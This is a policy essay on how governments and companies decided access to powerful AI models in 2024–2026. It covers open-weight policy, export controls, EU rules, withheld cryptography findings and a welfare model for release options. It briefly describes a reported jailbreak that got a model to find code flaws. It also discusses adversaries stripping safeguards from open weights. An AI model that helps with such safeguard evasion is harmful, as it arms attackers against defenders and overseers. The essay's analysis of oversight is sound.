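A citizens' panel can advise a company on releasing a model, but only a government can overrule the company's decision. Between 2024 and 2026, officials in the United States, the European Union and China took positions on who should have powerful models. The table shows whose interest they named, what evidence they cited, whether they published their reasons, and how anyone could challenge or revisit each decision.

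| Decision | Interest named | Evidence cited | Reasons published? | Route to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US report on open weights, July 2024 | Small companies, researchers, nonprofits, individuals | Public comments and existing studies | Yes, at length | Continued monitoring |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American business, government and research | General arguments | Yes, briefly | None set |
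| US executive order, June 2026 | National security, infrastructure, American industry | None in the order | Aims only | Creates no right to sue |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security | A reported way around safeguards | No | Mainly negotiation |
| US House chairs' report, November 2026 | National security | Companies' use of Chinese models | Yes | Advice only |
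| EU AI Act, 2024 | Health, safety, rights, economic growth | A computing threshold as a sign of risk | Yes | European Commission and EU courts |
| China's tolerance of open weights | Development and security | None published | General principles only | No published route |
| US cryptography findings, December 2026 | "The American people and the world" | Undisclosed research | Conclusions only | None announced |

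### American policy on open weights

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study and consulted the public. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), considers three policies: restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restricting weights "at this time".

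Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA therefore wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access. But it also found that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

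This was a sensible answer for the models of 2024, when there was little evidence that open weights had added much danger in most fields. It is weaker as a long-term policy because if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict only the next one. NTIA said its report offered relatively little insight into future releases, so a company can't use it to justify publishing a much more capable model in 2026. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but government testers have since examined several Chinese models in roughly the way NTIA recommended.

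The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the administration's July 2025 plan as a road map for winning what the White House calls the "AI race". In support of open models, the administration cited start-ups' independence from any one supplier, control over sensitive data and researchers' needs. It wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and thought they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to release each model.

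The first three arguments are about benefits that people could get from an open model made in any country, while the last two are about which country supplies it. If a university in Brazil would otherwise use Alibaba's Qwen, an American model of equal quality adds little for the university, although the United States may gain influence. The plan gave no estimate of either kind of benefit.

Officials have judged Chinese open models very differently. Uren reports that in July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Uren opposed an outright ban on foreign open models because they were cheaper, ran on a company's own hardware and had proved useful in security work. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quoted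 a former White House adviser, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worried about how losing access to all the Chinese models would affect research.

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this use a security risk and thought replacing the models later would take companies years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and strengthening American open models.

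The examples are good evidence of demand and growing dependence but weaker evidence of danger, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't send its data to China. A stronger security case would include tests of the models for hidden behaviour or a tendency to write insecure code. The chairs' proposal is at least narrower than a general ban, and it would leave most researchers and small businesses free to use the models.

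### Early access for the US government

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, to use classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to an unreleased covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

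The arrangement gives defenders access before others, starting with the government. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate patch distribution. The clearinghouse could matter more than early access, because Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them.

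The order never uses the phrase "public interest". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order presents no evidence that 30 days is the right length. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn what worries the government. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

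Two clauses in the order limit what anyone can demand. Under one, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. Under the other, the order creates no rights that a person could enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners couldn't use it to sue for access.

The government may have more control in practice than the first clause suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether the government prevented harm or delayed something useful.

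Trump added another voluntary agreement on September 29. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those audits would be more useful to the public if the auditors could publish their findings without the companies' approval.

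### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On June 12, ten days after the June order, Anthropic received a mandatory directive from the Commerce Department to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night.

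Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

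Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk, and the company had an obvious interest in making it. If its account is right, shutting down Fable protected nobody from that technique, because an attacker could switch to GPT-5.5. The government may have had other evidence that it didn't share. Publishing a working jailbreak would also have helped attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the method but not a general description of the danger.

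Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company, in what is called an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chip technology to China, but never one as broad as this directive. The article also notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, given that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

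The 2018 law contains no public-interest test. Its closest equivalent is an instruction to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States", and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The department published no such analysis for Fable and Mythos. The law also exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers.

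In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, told Congress that no other agency had to review the letter and that none had done so through the usual process (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained to the White House about the models' safeguards beforehand. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

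Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. His colleague Ami Bera asked whether officials could make the next developer come forward, since the June framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution, a threat that makes the framework voluntary only in a narrow sense.

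Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. S&P Global called the reversal partial, but Lutnick wrote that exports of the models no longer require a licence. Neither account explains which risk had been too high on June 12 or how much it had fallen by June 30.

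The remedy also fitted the stated problem badly. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while American hospitals and software companies lost access for 18 days. The government could stop a hosted model within hours, but it would have had no comparable way to stop one whose weights were already public, because US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction.

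### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

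| Proposal | Main backer | Distinctive measures |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican supports it | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm others; most measures start after 18 months |

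In practice, a power to block releases and a requirement to get approval differ mainly in who has to act first. With a power to block, officials must notice a dangerous model in time and decide to stop it. The MONITOR Act would instead require the developer to get approval, as Australian companies must before they cooperate with rivals. Requiring approval works better for open weights, because a block ordered after publication comes too late. But it also delays every advanced model, including those that turn out to be safe.

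An American approval requirement wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model abroad. If the regulator refused an American release, people could download the Chinese model instead, and the main effect of the refusal might be to change whose model they used. The regulator would have to consider this in each decision, without treating every foreign release as a reason to approve the next American one.

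A law could also require the regulator to consider only danger. The regulator would then have no reason to ask whether withholding a safe model deprived people of something valuable, or whether a hosted service would provide most of the benefit. The law would have to require evidence on both questions to serve as a public-interest test.

### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require such evidence. It treats open-source developers more leniently than others. Free and open-source AI systems are outside the Act unless somebody uses them for a purpose that the Act bans, classes as high-risk or makes subject to transparency rules. Developers of open-source general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, don't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act requires from others. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary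 of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use. That probably rules out Kimi K3's licence, which requires a separate agreement from some larger companies, and the "limited commercial terms" on Muse Spark Open.

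Legislators justified the exemption in the Act's introductory text by arguing that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing information about a model makes it more transparent. They applied this reasoning to open models as a class, so a developer doesn't have to show that its own model has benefited anyone.

The exemption for models ends at "systemic risk". The Act defines this through a model's effects on the European market or on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Analysts commonly estimate the number of operations as

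C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the number of operations used in training.
- N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 training operations, slightly above the threshold. Its developer would have to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. The developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky.

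One advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate before release whether a model exceeds it. But the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what an attacker could do with it. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can have dangerous abilities.

These rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though for models with open weights this would mainly affect official downloads. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

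The EU AI Act uses "public interest" as a legal standard for restricting AI systems. Under Article 82, national authorities can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act if it still threatens health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". High-risk systems include those used in hiring and medicine, and the rules for them apply later than those for general-purpose models. Article 82 doesn't require officials to find that releasing a system would serve the public interest.

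### China's support for openness and control

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing in a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, ten days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". Because of that second point, Webster (2026) disagrees with some observers who took the speech as approval of open weights whatever the risk. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government supports both aims and hasn't decided how to balance them.

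The opening article of China's 2023 rules for generative AI services includes the same two purposes among their aims, translated as protecting "national security and social public interests". As in the EU, the phrase states a purpose but gives no way to measure it. A company that offers the public in mainland China a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules don't cover developers who offer no such service, and they have no separate approval step for publishing weights.

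Webster argues that the Chinese government could certainly have stopped the country's companies from publishing weights, and infers that it found the risk of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. But officials published no decision on either model, so they may have allowed the releases without assessing them closely. Webster suggests that officials might approve of open models because these models bring Chinese companies users and investment, and challenge expensive American services while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

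He thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to change the policy, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. When he wrote in August, Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking in government tests. That was much less reassuring after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 eleven days later.

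Uren noted reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models. By early November, Z.ai and Moonshot had both since published stronger models, so any restrictions had not stopped them. Foreign users cannot tell how long these companies will keep publishing models, and they have no way to object if publication stops.

### Weaknesses in encryption kept secret

The most recent American case concerns what developers learned from their models rather than the models themselves. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems with no known fast solution, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government and consulted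 it on "what to disclose and when".

The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's new encryption standards. These standards, called post-quantum because they are meant to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

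The public learned about all this in a confusing order:

- **November 30:** Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption, including a theoretical attack. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack was impractical.
- **December 2:** The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes its warning of "a significant threat". In another statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".
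- **December 3:** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and confine future work to a small team coordinating with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied this.
- **December 5:** The companies issued their statement. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quoted the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who said AI companies must act "in the best interest of the American people and the world".

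The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. Mozilla can fix Firefox and send its users the update, but replacing an encryption method means changing websites, bank systems and devices worldwide. Publishing a way to break the encryption would give attackers a head start of years over the slowest defenders. Rivals would learn where to look just from the name of the affected algorithm. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the work.

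Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, once they can break the encryption. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, there is a danger if x + y > z, where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch to new encryption takes, and z is how long it will be before somebody can break the old kind. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs three years to switch, an attack that becomes possible within the next 13 years could expose some of them. An early warning can therefore be useful before the threat is immediate, even if it leaves out the method of attack.

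The companies and the government did give that warning, but they did not say how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the joint statement as suggesting that the companies are not close to completely breaking any modern encryption. VandeHei reports that the developers think they plausibly could break it with enough computing power. Johnson describes how people, not knowing how serious the weaknesses were, speculated in increasingly dire terms about banks and the internet. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week.

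*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that developers may need to delay publishing details while others assess the danger and prepare. But she distinguishes this caution from slowing the research, because people trust encryption only after experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery.

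The joint statement supports her on this last point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third developer could well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. Nobody could enforce such safeguards on an open-weight model with similar mathematical ability.

The government also has a conflict of interest. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. Its public advice works against that interest, since a weakness loses its value as people stop using the affected encryption. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the arrangement if someone besides the NSA and the two companies also judged what the public should know.

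Withholding the methods for now seems justified, but the companies could disclose more without revealing them. They could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and publish a view on their severity. Outside experts published such a view on Anthropic's lattice attack within days, though that attack was safe to discuss openly. The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their papers, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws. The joint statement gives no date for releasing the methods and no milestone, such as the share of critical systems that must first adopt the new encryption.

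## Can the benefits and harms be weighed in one calculation?

NTIA found in 2024 that the added risks and benefits of open weights were extremely difficult to quantify. The later American decisions also came without a published estimate. Commey's welfare model shows what such an estimate would involve. It uses illustrative inputs to give each release option a single score, so we can see which assumptions decide the ranking.

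### How the model scores a release

The model compares four options:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and offers a hosted service or admits selected users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights, with safeguards, on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with built-in safeguards.
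- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

Keeping the model entirely private is not among them.

Three groups use the AI model: defenders, sophisticated adversaries and opportunistic attackers. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect systems. If the developer restricts the AI model, defenders can look for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries can too, for instance by stealing weights or downloading a foreign model. The calculation represents opportunistic attackers as a yearly amount of harm that grows as access gets easier.

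The score for each option is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

- W is the option's welfare.
- b(t) is the benefit per year at time t, including gains in privacy, competition and local control.
- H(t) is the harm per year at time t.
- ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which makes later effects count for less. At the baseline value of 0.35, an effect one year away counts for about 70% of an immediate one.
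- I is a one-time cost for expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights.

Part of the harm depends on how far sophisticated adversaries are ahead of defenders, and this part grows more than proportionally as their lead widens. The rest comes from opportunistic misuse.

When the yearly benefit and harm stay constant, the integral reduces to (b − H)/ρ. For safeguarded open weights, the baseline benefit is 0.34 a year and the harm is 0.596, so the integral is (0.34 − 0.596)/0.35, or −0.73. Subtracting the one-time cost of 0.38 leaves a score of −1.11. The table shows the same breakdown for all four baseline scores.

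| | Controlled access | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the capability gap | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Cost of delaying release | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| One-time cost | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| **Score** | **−1.46** | **−1.07** | **−1.11** | **−1.96** |

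The units don't stand for money or lives. The scores are all negative partly because they include attacks that would happen without the model, so only the differences between them matter.

The defender-first window comes out slightly ahead, and the breakdown shows that this is because it postpones opportunistic misuse and the one-time cost, not because defenders get a head start. Harm from the capability gap is almost the same as with immediate release, because only selected defenders have the model during the window. The window's best length is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it does not show how long a real window should last.

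The last two columns show why removable safeguards can still be worth having. Under the model's assumptions, sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Dropping them adds 0.17 in benefits and avoids 0.22 of harm from the capability gap, but adds 1.10 of harm from opportunistic misuse.

### Who gains most from a release

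A release adds little to the abilities of people who would soon have found a substitute anyway. Suppose, as in the formula for the defender-first window, that a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and releasing the weights makes a difference only in that case. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, the release adds an expected

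q × e^(−λt)

The table gives the result after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Group | λ | Average time to a substitute | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.39 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | They rarely find one | nearly 1 |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because restriction delays defenders for longer. This is the best argument in the model against withholding. But it holds only if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. If adversaries needed five years on average (λ = 0.2) and defenders needed eight months (λ = 1.5), release would add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

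The order can also change if one group has more use for the model. At the baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, which narrows the comparison to 0.43 against 0.47.

Neither version settles whether to release the model, because the good or harm a unit of capability does depends on who uses it. If a unit had an equally large effect in all three groups, the harm from the 1.39 units that attackers gain would outweigh the benefit from the 0.50 that defenders gain. If opportunistic attackers did only a tenth as much harm per unit, the two sides would be almost equal, with 0.50 for defenders against 0.49 for attackers. These comparisons leave out the one-time cost and any benefits other than defence.

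The calculation changes again if a hostile government already has an equivalent model. Withholding then doesn't reduce that government's abilities, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that control is justified in this case only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or permanent loss to make up for the weaker defence.

### When release overtakes control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less controlled access achieves. Commey derives the point at which release becomes better, using a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. The difference between the two scores is

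D(λ) = D(0) + G × λ/(λ + ρ)

- D(λ) is the score for release minus the score for control, when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at rate λ.
- D(0) is the same difference if those adversaries could never find a substitute.
- G is the discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the first day.

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the share of G that happens even under control. It approaches 1 as adversaries get faster. Setting D(λ) to zero gives the threshold rate:

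λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −D(0)/G

Suppose that G is 3 and the discount rate is 0.35. If release would be 2 units worse than control against adversaries who never find a substitute, θ is 2/3 and the threshold is 0.70. Release is then better if adversaries take less than about 17 months on average to find a substitute.

There isn't always a threshold. If release is 4 units behind control when adversaries have no substitute, even instant substitution can recover only 3, so control is better at any speed of substitution. This can happen when opportunistic misuse is severe or the one-time cost is large. If the other benefits of release are large enough to put it ahead when adversaries have no substitute, release is better at any speed.

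In the full model, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, safeguarded open weights do better than controlled access if sophisticated adversaries need less than about three years on average to find substitutes. The baseline assumes about one year, so open release does clearly better. But if the one-time cost of open release rose from 0.38 to more than about 1.22, controlled access would do better however quickly adversaries found substitutes.

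### Results for 2,048 sets of inputs

Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the baseline by running the model on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8%.

The amount of opportunistic misuse had the clearest effect on how often controlled access won. Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries, which people usually emphasise in public arguments about delay, mattered less. Controlled access won 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% of those with the fastest. The share won by safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as the assumed protection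 from having many independent defenders increased.

In 6.9% of the combinations, the best option led the next by less than 0.01 units, so those wins mean little. Most of these near ties were wins for the defender-first window, and they made up 118 of its 642 wins.

Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges around the same baseline.

| Best option | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
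|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| The other two options combined | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

Controlled access looks like a minor exception when the ranges are narrow, but when they are wide it won almost as often as safeguarded open weights, which won 33.4% of the time. Both results come from the same model, and only the analyst's choice of extremes differs.

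The percentages are therefore shares of the cases that Commey chose to include. Publishing safeguarded weights won in 43.6% of those cases, which doesn't mean it has a 43.6% chance of being right. The shares probably also depend on the choice of units. The reference range for defenders runs from 0.35 to 1.20 substitutes a year, or average waits from 2.9 years down to 10 months. Spreading the points evenly by rate puts half of them below a wait of about 15 months, whereas spreading them evenly by waiting time would raise that midpoint to about 22 months.

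The exercise does show which disagreements affect the choice of policy. Two people who disagree about how quickly China could copy a model may still prefer the same policy. They are more likely to prefer different policies if they disagree about how many opportunistic attackers would use the model.

### Weaknesses of a single score

All the inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the most important ones. Better data would help, but some problems come from the structure of the model.

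The first is the order of the benefits. From least to most beneficial, the baseline ranks the options as controlled access, the defender-first window, safeguarded open weights and minimally restricted open weights. The 2,048 combinations change the size of the differences but never the order of the options. This fixed order assumes much of what supporters and critics of open weights dispute. A cheap hosted service could help more people than a file that few can run. If the other three options brought the same benefits as controlled access, and the other baseline inputs stayed the same, controlled access would score best. Commey acknowledges that the order of benefits is the model's most consequential structural assumption.

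The discount rate also stays fixed. At 0.35, a harm five years away counts 17% as much as an immediate one. That is steep for a release whose effects could last as long as people keep copies of the model. The one-time cost can include lasting losses, but the analyst has to estimate them separately.

Another problem is that the model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. When another developer publishes a comparable AI model, defenders and attackers can download it on the same day. The groups also respond to each other, since attackers may look for new methods once defenders have patched the old ones. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this interaction as a game. The developer first commits to a release schedule, which determines the capabilities that an attacker and a defender then use to compete.

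In that game, the defender's welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on how capable both are. Giving both sides the model at once can trap the defender in a race where it becomes more capable without getting ahead, while early access for the defender alone creates a protective gap. But Landolt and colleagues consider a case in which both sides get their capability from the same model. The protection would be weaker if the adversary could get a substitute elsewhere, a case that Commey's model covers better.

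Catastrophic losses are the hardest to handle. Suppose that publishing an AI model's weights could cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units in the calculation. If the probability is 0.038%, the expected loss is 0.38, the baseline figure. If it is 0.13%, the expected loss is 1.3, and controlled access scores better than safeguarded open weights at any adversary speed. No existing test can distinguish between two probabilities this small, so the score would depend on a number that was largely the analyst's guess.

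### Limits that benefits cannot override

A single score can also justify exposing a few people to extreme danger if enough others benefit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the decision guide of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes this objection to weighing costs against benefits alone, because the method sets no upper limit on risk. HSE therefore sorts risks into three regions. It generally rejects risks in the highest region whatever their benefits, and treats those in the lowest as insignificant. People can accept a risk in the middle region for the sake of its benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

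For members of the public, the guide puts the upper boundary at an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and the lower one at 1 in a million. Suppose that a release would save 200 lives a year across a country but expose each of the 10,000 people who depend on a vulnerable water system to a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death. The expected result is 190 fewer deaths a year, so adding up the deaths favours release. HSE's upper boundary would rule it out, because the risk to each of those people is ten times too high. However, HSE describes its figures as guidelines and allows higher risks for exceptional reasons.

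*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how to apply such limits to AI. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. For example, the threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead sets what a model must not be able to do without further protection. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test an ability more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

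Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once a model is ready to sell. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Nor does it avoid the problem of tiny probabilities, since someone still has to judge whether a release exceeds the threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

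Benefits still affect where people set the limit under this approach. Maritime regulators, for instance, looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify a given risk of death, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances. Revenue would be an especially poor measure for open-weight models, since a model that is free to download could help millions of people while earning its developer almost nothing.

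Company policies differ on when benefits can be weighed against risks. Meta's risk levels make no exception for large benefits. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before an external release. But for a model with critical capabilities, Google can go without the recommended protection against theft of the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't explain how to measure those benefits or risks.

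Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stops while others continue, and it promises reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies partly on how little risk the company adds. The argument about competitors may be correct, but outsiders no longer have a promise from Anthropic to stop at a given level of risk regardless of what others do.

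Under the EU's code of practice, developers must set measurable limits before deciding on a release and proceed only if every systemic risk is acceptable. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the limits themselves. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders.

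It seems best to use both methods for release decisions. For harms that could kill many people, someone other than the developer should first set a limit. A calculation like Commey's can then help to show which option within that limit brings the most benefit.

### The value of waiting

A calculation that favours publishing a model's weights can still be wrong about publishing them today if it leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. Economists call this quasi-option value, which *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) explains as what a decision-maker loses by ignoring the chance to delay and learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher recognised in 1974 that the idea, which economists developed for environmental questions, applies to any decision that involves uncertainty, new information and irreversible effects.

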